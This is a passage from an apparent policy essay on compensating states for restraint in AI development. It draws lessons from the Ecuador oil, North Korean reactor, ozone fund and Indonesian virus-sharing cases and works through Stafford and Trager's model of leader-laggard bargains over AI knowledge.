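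The drilling settled the question of additionality by showing that Ecuador had not been bluffing, but donors could not have known this when they were deciding whether to pay. If they had paid, the oil would have stayed in the ground and sceptics could still have argued that Ecuador would never have drilled for it.

### Reactors and oil for North Korea

The United States came closer to buying restraint in October 1994, when it signed the Agreed Framework with North Korea. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme within a month, let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitor the freeze, and eventually dismantle the plants. In return, according to the text in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), the United States would arrange for light-water reactors with a capacity of about 2,000 megawatts by a target date of 2003. Until the first reactor was ready,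 it would supply heavy oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, to "offset the energy foregone".

The oil at least has a baseline, because engineers can estimate how much power the frozen reactors would have produced. That lost power does not explain the size of the new reactors North Korea was promised. The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), which the United States, Japan and South Korea set up to build them, lists what North Korea froze: a working 5-megawatt experimental reactor, unfinished reactors of 50 and 200 megawatts, and a partly built plant for separating plutonium. The frozen reactors total 255 megawatts, nearly all of it unfinished, against the 2,000 on offer. The rest of the offer was surely for North Korea's option to make nuclear weapons, which the agreement did not put a figure on.

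North Korea had already promised not to make nuclear weapons when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the United States was arguably paying for the same promise again. Under the formula, though, an earlier promise matters only if the state would have kept it without payment, and in 1994 American officials had good reason to doubt that North Korea would.

The payers were also not always the people who had set the price. GAO (1997), the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the reactors were estimated to cost $4 billion and that South Korea and Japan were expected to cover most of it. Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project* gives a later figure of $4.6 billion, with South Korea paying 70%. The Congressional Research Service (2005) puts American payments through KEDO at $403.7 million between 1995 and 2004.

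Both sides saved their largest concessions for late in the process. North Korea would finish dismantling its plants only when the new reactors were complete, and the suppliers would hand over the key nuclear components only after North Korea had satisfied the inspectors about its past activities. This limited what either side could lose if the other cheated, and it also meant that after eight years neither had done anything hard to undo.

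In 2002 reports emerged that North Korea had a secret programme to enrich uranium, which is another route to a bomb. This was a kind of leakage inside one country, because the payments were tied mainly to a list of plutonium plants and the suspected work was elsewhere. KEDO stopped the oil from December. By the end of that month North Korea had expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced it was leaving the treaty and restarted its main nuclear site at Yongbyon. KEDO cancelled the reactor project in May 2006, when, according to NTI's *Geumho-Jigu Light Water Reactor Site*, it was 34.5% complete. North Korea tested a nuclear device that October.

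The Agreed Framework did freeze the Yongbyon plants for about eight years, which may have been a bargain for the American share of the cost. But the freeze did not last, and the deal set an awkward example, because much of the capacity that earned North Korea its offer was still under construction.

### What the ozone fund pays for

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits countries to phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In Kigali in 2016, its members added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), replacement coolants that do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate. Richer members pay into a Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing without the chemicals.

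The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* covers a narrow set of costs. When a refrigerator factory has to change its coolant, the Multilateral Fund can pay for converting the production line, for patents and designs, for retraining staff, and for higher running costs during a limited transition. Officials are supposed to choose the cheapest effective option and take any savings into account. If a chemical plant has to close, the fund can also cover lost profits and compensation for workers, as UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) sets out. Somebody can check those profits because the plant already exists and has accounts.

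The committee that runs the fund, which in 2025 had seven members from developing countries and seven from donors, also limits how much firms can receive. A maker of household refrigerators can get up to $13.76 for each kilogram of HFCs it stops using, so one that uses 100 tonnes a year could get at most about $1.4 million. Smaller firms in some sectors can get more per kilogram.

To deter people from building factories for the sake of the payment, the committee limits the fund's support to capacity that existed before 1 January 2020 or 1 January 2024, depending on the country group. Anyone who opens an HFC factory after the cut-off date pays for converting it.

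Countries with low consumption also qualify for funding. One that uses less than 15 tonnes of HFCs a year to service equipment can receive $135,000 towards the first 10% cut, and the amount rises in steps to $360,000. In return, it must promise to meet that target without asking for more money and report on how it used each instalment before it gets the next.

The results are much better than in the other two cases. TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), from the protocol's panel of technical and economic advisers, reports $4.38 billion in approved funding for 10,363 projects in 144 countries. According to UNEP, projects have removed about 498,600 weighted tonnes of ozone-depleting capacity, slightly more than the 488,800 the fund expected. Countries worldwide have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, though the fund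 is responsible for only part of that reduction, since rich countries made their own cuts.

Donors still haggle over funding. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the advisers estimated the need for 2027 to 2029 at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. In November 2026 members settled on $695 million, including $335 million carried over. The Ozone Secretariat calls this amount adequate. It also reports that the emissions countries declare of the potent gas HFC-23 still don't match the levels scientists observe in the air.

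### Why it worked better, and how far AI could copy it

The ozone fund pays for factory conversions that can be checked. An inspector can visit the factory and an accountant can read the invoice, whereas Ecuador could only point to oil that was still in the ground. The fund pays the cost of switching, not the whole value of the old product. This does not really solve additionality, because some of the factories might have switched anyway, but it reduces the money wasted on those that would have.

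The bigger advantage was that substitutes existed. A refrigerator maker that changed its coolant could still sell refrigerators, so its country gave up very little of V. Once the new line was running, the maker had little reason to switch back, which solved much of the permanence problem. Almost every country belongs to the protocol, and members may not trade the controlled chemicals with outsiders, so production had few places to move. Ecuador had nothing comparable to sell in place of its oil, and North Korea was offered another source of electricity but no substitute for the bomb.

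One could write a similar rule for AI. A fund would pay the itemised costs of complying with a limit on training: registering chips, hosting inspectors, converting data centres built for large training runs to other work, and covering losses on cancelled orders. It would deduct whatever the state could recover by selling or reusing the hardware. Only data centres that existed before the talks began would count, so countries couldn't build one just to claim compensation. Countries with no large data centres, such as Kenya, would get a modest fixed sum for officials and training staff, as the ozone fund's smallest clients do.

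The rule would suit a state whose programme was barely worth pursuing. It would do less for the state in the worked example, whose government expects to make $8 billion after costs but would get back only its expenses. Access to other countries' models could make up part of the difference, because the state could use them in its hospitals and businesses much as it would have used its own. Those models would not replace the military edge or independence that a government might want from its own capability, and the capabilities that worry others most are likely to have no harmless substitute.

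V may also be far larger than in the example. Finke assumes that governments negotiating such limits would expect unrestricted AI development to bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth. If success were worth $4 trillion to the state instead of $400 billion, the same formula would give a price of $188 billion, more than forty times what the ozone fund has approved since 1991. No government is likely to pay that. A state with such expectations would refrain only for the sake of its own safety.

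Restraint is also harder to measure for AI. A kilogram of a coolant does the same damage whenever it is released, but a given amount of computing power produces a more capable model as methods improve, so a fund that paid per chip or per operation would have to keep revising its rates.

Restraint on AI may be somewhat easier to price than restraint on oil because, as Finke notes, most proposals to limit AI expect the limits to end. He pictures members raising the cap in steps as it becomes safer to go on. The payer would then be buying restraint for only some years, and could reduce the instalments as the cap rose. Finke also suggests that a state should give four months' notice before it withdraws, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. If the fund paid every four months, a state that gave notice could not collect far beyond the date it became free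 to build.

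## What a state can withhold: samples, data, minerals and chip-making tools

If payment for restraint depends on a country's chance of building a dangerous AI model, Kenya would get nothing. But it may have things that AI companies want, such as land, geothermal power and hospital records, and it could refuse to provide them without payment. Countries that supply genetic resources have always relied on this kind of leverage. It has seldom brought them as much as they hoped, although Indonesia once used it to change the rules for pandemic influenza by withholding virus samples.

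### Indonesia stops sending its viruses

For about fifty years, countries had sent free influenza samples to the WHO's laboratory network, which tracked changes in the viruses and passed suitable strains to vaccine makers. When people in Indonesia began catching the H5N1 bird flu virus in July 2005, the government sent its samples to laboratories in the United States and Hong Kong. By early 2007 Indonesia had recorded 81 human cases and 63 deaths, according to India Environment Portal's *Indonesia agrees to share bird flu virus samples with WHO*. Scientists wanted to know whether the virus was starting to spread easily between people.

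*Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008), from the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP, summarises Indonesian officials' account in a medical journal of what happened next. In April 2006 foreign scientists began presenting analyses of Indonesian viruses at meetings without asking or telling Indonesia. Late that year a journalist confirmed to officials that an Australian company was planning a vaccine based on a virus Indonesia had given to the network. WHO guidance from 2005 had promised that the laboratories would not pass viruses outside the network without the supplying country's permission.

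Indonesia also had trouble buying Tamiflu, an antiviral drug that the WHO was urging governments to stockpile. *The 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, a critical study of the dispute, recounts how Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, tried to buy some in 2006 and found that richer countries had ordered it first. The study counts this among the reasons she stopped sharing H5N1 samples with the WHO. Indonesia sent none after the end of 2006.

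Indonesia wanted a guaranteed share of whatever companies made from its viruses, above all vaccines it could afford. At one point it offered samples only to groups that would use them non-commercially, and by March 2007 it was insisting on a legal agreement before it shared samples. "Poorer countries shouldn't become a commercial target," Supari said, as reported in CIDRAP's *Indonesia wants legal pact on sharing H5N1 samples*.

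Indonesia based its case on the Convention on Biological Diversity, arguing that if Kenya controls its soil bacteria, Indonesia controls a virus found in its own people and poultry. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, thought the claim plausible in one respect, since no treaty in force at the time obliged any country to share influenza samples. But he doubted that the Convention was the right basis for it, because the Convention was meant to reward countries for looking after their plants and animals. Indonesia had not cultivated H5N1 and, like everyone else, hoped to get rid of it.

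New International Health Regulations, due to take effect in June 2007, obliged states to give the WHO "public health information". The United States said this included samples, which countries had to share without preconditions. Indonesia said the term covered facts, not physical samples of the virus. Fidler set out both readings and leaned towards the view that states had a duty to share samples for tracking the disease. That duty would still have left governments free to bargain over vaccines.

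### How a refusal became a framework

The WHO needed the samples and sought a settlement. In March 2007 the United States and Japan promised $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, make and stockpile vaccines, but Indonesia did not give way. In May the WHO's member states agreed at the last minute on a resolution that recognised states' sovereign right over their biological resources. They asked the director-general to set up an international vaccine stockpile and draft standard terms for sharing viruses.

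*Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* records that Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, with the main dispute unsettled. The talks then continued for more than three years. In 2008 the negotiators agreed to leave out seasonal influenza, which reduced what there was to share. In 2009 a different influenza virus, H1N1, caused a pandemic, and the unequal distribution of vaccines deepened the mistrust. Member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011.

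Indonesia got much of what it had asked for, but from companies. Fidler and Gostin, in *The WHO Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, explain that manufacturers had to pay half of the network's annual running costs and promise vaccines or other benefits in return for viruses. Rich governments promised nothing specific, not even a share of the vaccine they had bought for themselves. The framework does not legally bind states, but its contracts bind the manufacturers that sign them.

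By 2026 manufacturers had paid $350 million, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, and more than a hundred contracts had secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. These are large amounts by the standards of access and benefit-sharing. But the vaccines are owed only in an influenza pandemic, when governments will be tempted to keep doses made in their countries for domestic use.

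Supari's refusal to share samples probably mattered most as a way to put an old grievance on the agenda, which she could do because people feared this particular virus. Fidler and Gostin point out that every other country went on sharing its viruses through both the H5N1 and H1N1 outbreaks, so the network never came close to running out of samples. But many developing countries supported Indonesia's complaint, delegates from 109 countries came to the talks, and the WHO had to worry that others would copy Indonesia.

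### Somebody else usually has it

Even at the height of the dispute, Indonesia had less leverage over H5N1 samples than it seemed to. In February 2007 it tentatively agreed to give samples to Baxter, an American vaccine maker, in return for cheap vaccine and help building factories. Baxter had already made a vaccine from a Vietnamese strain, and India Environment Portal reports that it also worked against the Indonesian strain. In March, officials from about twenty countries with H5N1 outbreaks met in Jakarta. All the other delegations agreed to continue sharing samples, according to CIDRAP's *WHO, Indonesia reach accord on virus sharing*.

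Viruses also spread across borders, which can end a state's control over samples. During the Zika epidemic of 2016, Brazilian law held up the transfer of samples to foreign researchers. Then the virus reached Puerto Rico, a US territory, and scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could collect their own. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* (Horsington, Abbeloos and colleagues, 2023) notes that negotiating over the Brazilian samples then no longer served any purpose. The paper also reports that Saudi Arabia's claim to the MERS virus, which causes a severe lung disease, did more damage because it prevented sample sharing and set back work on drugs and vaccines.

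A provider can cause delay even when it cannot cut off supply for good, and users will make concessions to avoid delay. In 2024 the drug industry's main international association offered to accept mandatory commitments on supplying poorer countries with medicines in a pandemic, in exchange for free and unconditional access to pathogens and their sequences (Berman and Sharma 2024, *The Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing System*). Companies seem to have been more interested in getting rid of the paperwork than in any one country's pathogens.

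James Love, of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, warned negotiators in September 2026 that tying benefits to access does not give reliable leverage, because countries share pathogens non-exclusively and users have alternative sources (Love 2026, *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*). If Kenya sends a virus to a laboratory that is allowed to pass it on, a manufacturer need not deal with Kenya. If Uganda has the same virus, the manufacturer need not deal with that laboratory either. Love would rather governments used their power to authorise and sell the finished product, which does not depend on who supplied the virus.

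### What one more species is worth

Economists had found the same weakness in ordinary genetic resources a decade before Indonesia's dispute. After the Convention, many people hoped drug companies would pay enough for access to forests to make saving them worthwhile. Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, asked how much a company should pay for one more species to test when it already has a great many others.

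The extra species matters only if it contains a useful compound and none of the others does. Let p be the chance that any one species has the compound, and n the number of species already available. The chance that the extra species makes the difference is then

p × (1 − p)ⁿ

Raising p makes the first factor larger and the second much smaller. If useful species are common, the company will find one without the extra species. If they are rare, the extra species probably lacks the compound too. With 250,000 species, the number Simpson and colleagues used, the formula gives these results:

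| Chance that a given species has the compound | Number expected among 250,000 | Chance that one extra species makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2.5 million | 0.1 | 1 in 2.8 million |
| 1 in 250,000 | 1 | 1 in 680,000 |
| 1 in 83,333 | 3 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 1 in 25,000 | 10 | 1 in 550 million |

The last column never exceeds about 1 in 680,000, whatever the value of p. Simpson and colleagues also counted the cost of testing, which makes species with very poor odds hardly worth testing and moves the most favourable odds to about 1 in 83,333. Even at those odds, they valued an extra species at only about $9,000, and slightly different assumptions lowered the figure drastically. Their estimate for land in the places richest in species was less than $21 a hectare, far less than a farmer or logger could make from it.

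The calculation assumes that every species is equally likely to yield a useful compound. Rausser and Small (2000), in *Valuing Research Leads*, objected that drug researchers use what they already know, such as which plant families tend to produce active compounds, to decide what to test first. A lead with unusually good odds saves a company a lot of searching, and its owner can charge for some of that saving, earning what economists call an information rent.

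Suppose each test costs $1,000. At odds of 1 in 83,333, a company would need about 83,000 tests on average to find what it wants, which would cost $83 million. Searching a group of plants with odds of 1 in 1,000 would cost about $1 million, saving the company $82 million, so a country that controlled those plants could ask for a large payment. If new equipment cut the cost of a test to $10, the saving would shrink to about $820,000. Rausser and Small found that the rent a resource can earn falls in this way as search gets cheaper, and that when genetic material is abundant, a more profitable drug hardly raises it. In their simulations, some resources could still be valuable enough to pay for conservation.

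Both papers can be right, because they describe different sellers. A country with an ordinary patch of forest is offering a small chance of a valuable discovery. Indonesia had something closer to Rausser and Small's promising lead, because its virus was already known to be dangerous. A state that wants to bargain over AI by withholding something should ask which position it is in.

### Inputs to AI, and who holds them

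Many countries supply something that AI developers use, and a few supply something that developers cannot easily buy elsewhere.

| Input | Who can refuse it | How easily a developer can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Data already online | almost nobody | it already has a copy |
| New or private data | governments, hospitals, communities, companies | usually easy, harder for rare data |
| Critical minerals | mining countries, and above all countries that refine | slow, because refineries take years to build |
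| Chip-making equipment | the Netherlands, Japan, the United States | very hard for the most advanced machines |
| Sites and power | any country with land and electricity | easy before construction, costly afterwards |
| Support for a treaty | every state | one state is replaceable, a large bloc is not |

**Training data.** Developers have already copied most of the open web, so a government that blocks them today withholds mostly what people write from now on. It may have more leverage if it withholds records that were never online, such as medical scans or recordings in a language with few speakers. But a developer can sell a good model without them, and withholding them partly hurts the country's own people, whose language the model will handle badly.

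The AI and ABS bargains overlap in biological data. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, and the chip company Nvidia trained a model called Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from more than 100,000 species. The model can generate new sequences, including working viruses that kill bacteria. Bot Populi, a technology and development commentary website, calls this biopiracy. It makes a fairly standard benefit-sharing claim, that the sequences originally came from samples taken from farmers, patients and communities who were never asked.

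Genetic sequence data gives a country very little leverage because the sequences are already public. Even if one country could withdraw the sequences of its own species, a model trained on 100,000 others would probably lose little. Simpson and colleagues made the same point about drugs.

Countries can do more about species that nobody has sequenced yet. Basecamp Research, a British company, has built a private database largely through agreements with communities, national parks and environmental agencies, and it promises them a share of the profits from any product. Bot Populi objects that the company pays communities mostly for the work of collecting, and that they get none of the value investors already see in the database. A provider that accepted this criticism would ask for payment when the data is transferred instead of waiting for a share of profits from a drug.

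The Cali Fund offers an alternative to withholding. Bot Populi reports that the 2024 decision behind the fund names AI companies among the users of sequence data who are expected to contribute. This apparently applies only to AI services that use such data, so a company that sells a chatbot and uses no genetic data may not be covered. Bot Populi cites a rough estimate that a few large companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, would have owed between $1.5 billion and $3.74 billion on 2024 figures, and says none of them paid. Contributions are voluntary, so the companies broke no rule.

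**Critical minerals.** Chips and the magnets, cooling equipment and power systems used with them need metals that only a few countries produce. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and precision machinery. When it began requiring export licences for several of them in April 2025, some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines within weeks. Other countries have deposits, but opening a mine and a refinery takes years, and a refusal to export hurts buyers in the meantime. A country that only mines ore has less leverage, because refineries can often buy ore elsewhere.

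A state that withholds supplies tends to weaken its leverage, because buyers who have suffered one interruption will pay more for a second supplier. Vaccine makers could similarly turn to Vietnam's strain when they could not get Indonesia's.

The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines used to print the most advanced chips, so a buyer who is refused one cannot get it from another country. Several suppliers in Japan, Germany and the United States make other parts or tools that the process needs. Each of them can hold up production alone, whereas countries with similar soil bacteria undercut each other.

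The states that can withhold chip-making tools are rich and mostly American allies. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to ship its most advanced machines to China. Nobody offered China anything in return. Withholding equipment can limit what a state builds even if that state promises no restraint. Suppliers can therefore withhold it instead of offering an inducement, as well as to demand one.

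A developer planning a data centre can compare offers from many governments, so Kenya's geothermal power competes with Norwegian dams and Gulf gas. Once the centre is built, the host government gains leverage, because the owner cannot move the power lines or cooling plant and the government can raise taxes or cut the electricity. Companies know this and ask for guarantees before they build. The chips lose value within a few years, so a host that waits too long to use its leverage may have only outdated hardware to bargain over.

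**Support for a treaty.** Mexico's votes mattered in the nuclear talks because the rest of Latin America stood with it. Developing countries are using their consent in much the same way in pandemic negotiations. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account for the advocacy group Third World Network, quotes a developing-country delegate on what would happen if richer states kept refusing early benefits: "We will not be able to take obligations to share pathogen materials."

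The bloc's position is stronger than Indonesia's was in 2007, because the WHO needs these member states to make a global system work, whereas a manufacturer can find another virus. On AI, the same bloc could refuse to endorse limits that the United States and China want everyone to accept. Its refusal would have less effect on a deal between those two alone, since neither needs Kenya's signature to limit its own training runs.

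### The San Francisco Declaration

The countries that matter most to the AI supply chain have begun to organise, though they are not asking for a share of the profits. On 15 November 2026 the US State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign later that week, although some EU members worried that the American rules were too broad and would limit their freedom to regulate.

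The declaration belongs to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the materials and technology behind AI. The signatories agreed to share responsibility for the safety of these supply chains, to depend less on any single source, and to respond together to economic coercion. They count software, materials and know-how as sensitive technology, along with the parts and raw materials needed to make them. They also want to protect ports, energy systems and communications. The State Department proposed five working groups, including one on supply-chain security and another on the use of AI in important industries.

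The declaration has had limited practical force so far. Guancha notes that the signatories have not agreed on a common list of controlled technologies or any binding limits on exports to China. The declaration also sets no price for minerals or power.

The initiative aims to counter the leverage described above when an opponent holds it. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads it, complained in Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* that rivals were using supply chains for political coercion, and that "dependency is being used as a leash". If the plan succeeds, it will weaken China's hold on rare earths, and also the bargaining position of any poorer country hoping to charge more for its ore. The ten signatories include no African or Latin American state. China's foreign ministry answered on 16 November that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed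 and exclusive circles around it. That statement is also a bid for support from countries outside the pact.

### A supplier's bargain

The comparison with genetic resources works well for a country that supplies an input to AI. The country has something a user wants, it can set conditions before handing it over, and its share can rise with use, measured in tonnes of ore or megawatt-hours. It could learn from thirty years of access and benefit-sharing to ask for some payment early and to join with other suppliers of the same input. Its claim does not depend on being able to build a frontier model, which most countries could not do.

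Buying an input such as data or minerals from a state does not commit that state to restraint in building AI. Restraint has to be a separate term, with its own compensation and checks. The state's leverage over that compensation comes from the AI it could build, not from the inputs it can supply.

Governments could still put both terms in one contract. A mineral exporter might get better prices and cheap access to American models in return for supplying rare earths steadily and promising not to train models above a certain size. If it kept delivering the metals but broke the promise, the obvious penalty would be to stop the payments. The exporter could then stop the shipments, and the United States would have to decide how badly it needed the metals.

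## The threat to build and the promise to keep paying

If the United States stopped paying the mineral exporter, the exporter could stop shipping. A state that has sold only restraint would have to respond by starting to build. How much that threat worries the frontier state depends on the other state's remaining chance of success, which usually shrinks the longer that state holds back.

### Who performs first

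In an ABS deal the provider goes first. Kenya hands over its bacteria and may then wait fifteen years for a royalty. Taking them back would be of little use, because by then the company has its own cultures and sequences. Kenya has to rely on the contract, on a court willing to enforce it, and on the company's wish to come back for other samples. Its bargaining position gets much worse at the handover but only slightly worse during the wait.

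In an AI bargain, the leader keeps paying and the other state keeps holding off on building, and either can stop. This seems safer at first than the ABS deal, since a state that isn't paid loses one instalment and can resume building. But resuming gets harder with time, because its engineers may have found other jobs, its chips have aged, and the leader has kept improving. The threat to resume may be almost as strong after one year as it was at the start, but after ten it may be very weak, and the leader, knowing this, has less reason to pay.

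North Korea avoided this problem in 1994 by freezing its plutonium plants and putting off their dismantling, so it could restart them soon after the oil stopped.

### A race in which the leader can share

Stafford and Trager worked out when a threat like this can sustain a bargain. Their 2022 working paper is mainly a mathematical model of a race between two states, a leader and a laggard, with the nuclear treaty as its case study.

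Each state has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in whole steps, and the gap is the number of steps between them. In every period each state chooses whether to do research. Research costs 1, and all other gains and losses are measured against that cost. A state that does research has a fixed chance of making a discovery, which moves it up one step, so with luck the state that is behind can catch up and overtake the other. Its research also has a fixed chance of causing a failure, such as an accident, which harms both states equally.

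One of the steps is far more valuable than the others. Stafford and Trager call it transformative AI, meaning a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Neither state knows how many steps away it is, and each new discovery by the leading state has the same chance of being that breakthrough. The race ends when one state reaches it. In every later period, that state receives a benefit and the other suffers a loss.

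Ordinary steps are worth something too. If both states have a step, they split its benefit, and if only the leader has it, the leader keeps the whole benefit. At the end of each period, the leader can share as many steps as it likes, but it loses half the benefit of each shared step from then on. The laggard faces no risk of failure with a step it receives, because the leader has already tried it.

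Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older step, so the gap between them stays the same. No court enforces the deal. If the leader fails to hand over a step or the laggard does any research, cooperation ends for good and both states do what they would have done without a deal, which is usually to race. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first and does not share that last discovery. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and both states suffer fewer failures because only the leader is experimenting.

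In this model, the laggard holds back and accepts that it will come second, while the leader keeps building at full speed.

### Too close or too far

A longer lead sometimes makes a deal easier or unnecessary. If ordinary AI advances bring in little, a laggard that has fallen far enough behind gives up without any deal, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect. The effect can also work through a deal, when failures are so harmful that the leader, however far ahead, would rather go on sharing than have the laggard experiment.

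In other cases a deal exists only when the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large, which is called the Goldilocks effect. This happens when being first matters a lot and ordinary advances are valuable enough that even a laggard with no hope of winning would keep doing research. A laggard just behind the leader would rather try to win than make a deal. A leader far in front has little fear of losing, so it would rather keep its discoveries and accept a race.

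In Stafford and Trager's example, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery in each period, and a discovery by the state in front has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. An ordinary step is worth 0.9 a period. Each state's research causes failures that lower both sides' payoffs by an average of 0.25 a period. The winner gains 1 a period and the loser loses 4. A gain next period counts for 95% of the same gain now.

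With these figures, the model gives the totals below, which add up everything each state expects to gain or lose from the moment it must decide onward. The leader must decide, just after a discovery, whether to hand over an older step or keep it.

| Gap | Laggard keeps the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader withholds | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 | the laggard breaks the deal |
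| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 | both keep it |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 | the leader breaks the deal |

At a gap of 1, the laggard would win a race about 35% of the time, so it prefers racing to the deal. At a gap of 2, its chance falls to 24%, and the deal is better. At a gap of 3, its chance is 17% and it would sign, but the leader is no longer worried enough to share. The same is true at every larger gap.

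The laggard's total under the deal is negative even at a gap of 2, because the knowledge it receives does not quite make up for the harm it expects from coming second. It still signs, since racing would be worse.

Stafford and Trager then lower the penalty for losing the race from 4 per period to 1, and no deal exists at any gap. The laggard would now take a deal even when it is only one step behind, since it expects 23.5 from a deal and 21.0 from racing. But at that gap the leader would get 27.9 by withholding and 26.8 by sharing, so it withholds and both sides race. Lower stakes make cooperation harder here because the leader was sharing only out of fear of losing.

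Higher stakes don't simply make the deal easier, though. If losing reduced a state's payoff by 8 a period, the deal would work only at a gap of 3, because the laggard would need to be further behind before it gave up and the leader would need to be further ahead before it stopped worrying. More dangerous research would affect the deal more. If each state's failures reduced both sides' payoffs by 0.5 a period instead of 0.25, the leader would keep sharing at any distance, and the deal would hold at every gap of 2 or more. A frontier state that mainly fears accidents in other countries is therefore more likely to keep sharing than one that mainly fears being overtaken.

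The value of ordinary AI has the opposite effect. As it rises, both states are more tempted to cheat, and Stafford and Trager find that above a certain level no gap allows a deal.

### Why cash can run out

If the leader paid money instead, the laggard would learn nothing from the payments, so every discovery by the leader would widen the gap. In the example, a laggard that starts two steps behind and does no research would be ten steps behind after about twenty periods, if neither side had reached transformative AI by then. Its chance of winning a race would have fallen from 24% to a little over 1%.

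Stafford and Trager show how this can prevent a deal. If a laggard ten steps behind would give up racing without being paid, the leader will stop paying once the gap reaches ten. At a gap of nine, the laggard expects the payments to end and has a better chance of winning now than it will later, so it resumes research. The leader foresees this and stops paying at eight. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, back to the one they started with, so they never sign. One large payment at the outset also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

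Cash can work when discoveries come slowly, because the leader may go on paying for so long that the laggard doesn't much mind that the payments will eventually stop. For some parameter values, only a cash deal works. Under a cash deal, the danger of a race also shrinks as the gap grows, so an unexpected event is less likely to start one. Sharing technology succeeds where cash fails mainly when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. Many people in the industry would say that ordinary discoveries come quickly today, but far fewer would agree that transformative AI is probably far off.

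Technology sharing lasts longer because the gap stays constant, so the laggard's threat to build is as strong in year ten as in year one. Shared technology helps the recipient build, which is a drawback of using it as an inducement, but in this model it is also why the recipient can believe the leader's promise. The leader has to share the right amount, though. In the example, sharing one step too many would reduce the gap from 2 to 1, and a laggard that would otherwise keep its word would break it. This is the risk behind Dennis and colleagues' warning that sharing can feed a race.

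Nobody knows how to count steps of AI knowledge in practice. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. If the lead were eight months, American laboratories might release their methods after an eight-month delay, and China would in return refrain from certain training runs. Such a deal looks unlikely at present, given the debate over export controls.

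### Access to a model on somebody else's computers

Most proposals offer laggards paid or subsidised access to a model that stays on the developer's computers, which is something between cash and knowledge. Stafford and Trager mention such access only in a footnote, as another way to compensate a laggard, so any claim about how it would fare in their model is an inference.

Access to a hosted model seems to resemble cash. Customers who send questions to the model do not learn how to build one, so the laggard falls further behind and its threat to resume building weakens. In one way access is worse than cash for the recipient, because a government can keep payments it has not spent but loses the use of the model on the day the supplier cuts it off. After five years of access, its hospitals and tax offices depend on the model. The leader's promise therefore becomes harder to enforce as the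 laggard comes to need it more.

Some knowledge does leak out through distillation, in which developers train one model on the answers of another. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic blames unauthorised distillation for how quickly Chinese rivals are closing the gap. If Anthropic is right, China already gets some of what a technology-sharing bargain would give it, and has promised nothing in return. An American supplier would surely write a ban on distillation into any access deal. The ban would make the deal safer for the supplier but also more like a cash payment, because China could use the model without being allowed to train its own models on the answers.

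Dennis and colleagues see the same danger from the recipient's side. They expect that leading AI states may use their control of AI to extract political concessions, as countries that control oil or financial networks do now. A state that gave up its own programme in return for access would find it hard to resist. Suppose the United States first asks Kenya not to train large models, then to buy only American cloud services, then to vote with it at the United Nations. The original deal covered only the first request, but by the third, refusing might mean losing the service that runs Kenya's hospitals.

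An ABS provider is less exposed to this. A drug company that falls out with Kenya can stop buying samples and contest the royalties, but it cannot shut down Kenya's clinics.

Dennis and colleagues say that benefit-sharing schemes will probably need mechanisms for commitment and accountability. There are a few ways to provide them:

- **A second supplier.** Both frontier states are looking for partners. China's Global AI Governance Initiative promises AI infrastructure, products and services to poorer countries, and the United States pledged $100 million for a similar partnership in 2024. A country that can turn to Beijing has less to fear from Washington, unless its contract makes it use one supplier only.
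- **Money held in advance.** A third party could hold several years of payments and release them in instalments, much as the UN Development Programme held the contributions for Ecuador's oil. This covers a broken promise for as long as the money lasts.
- **Keeping some ability to build.** Stafford and Trager note that a real agreement might let the laggard do research in related areas, as states without nuclear weapons may do civilian nuclear research. Some forty states can still build nuclear weapons, which alarms people who worry about proliferation but also means that those states never lost their threat.
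- **Shared keys.** Finke describes proposals in which the members of an agreement jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt development by withholding its key. A laggard with a key would have a threat that does not decay at all, since it would not depend on the laggard's own programme.

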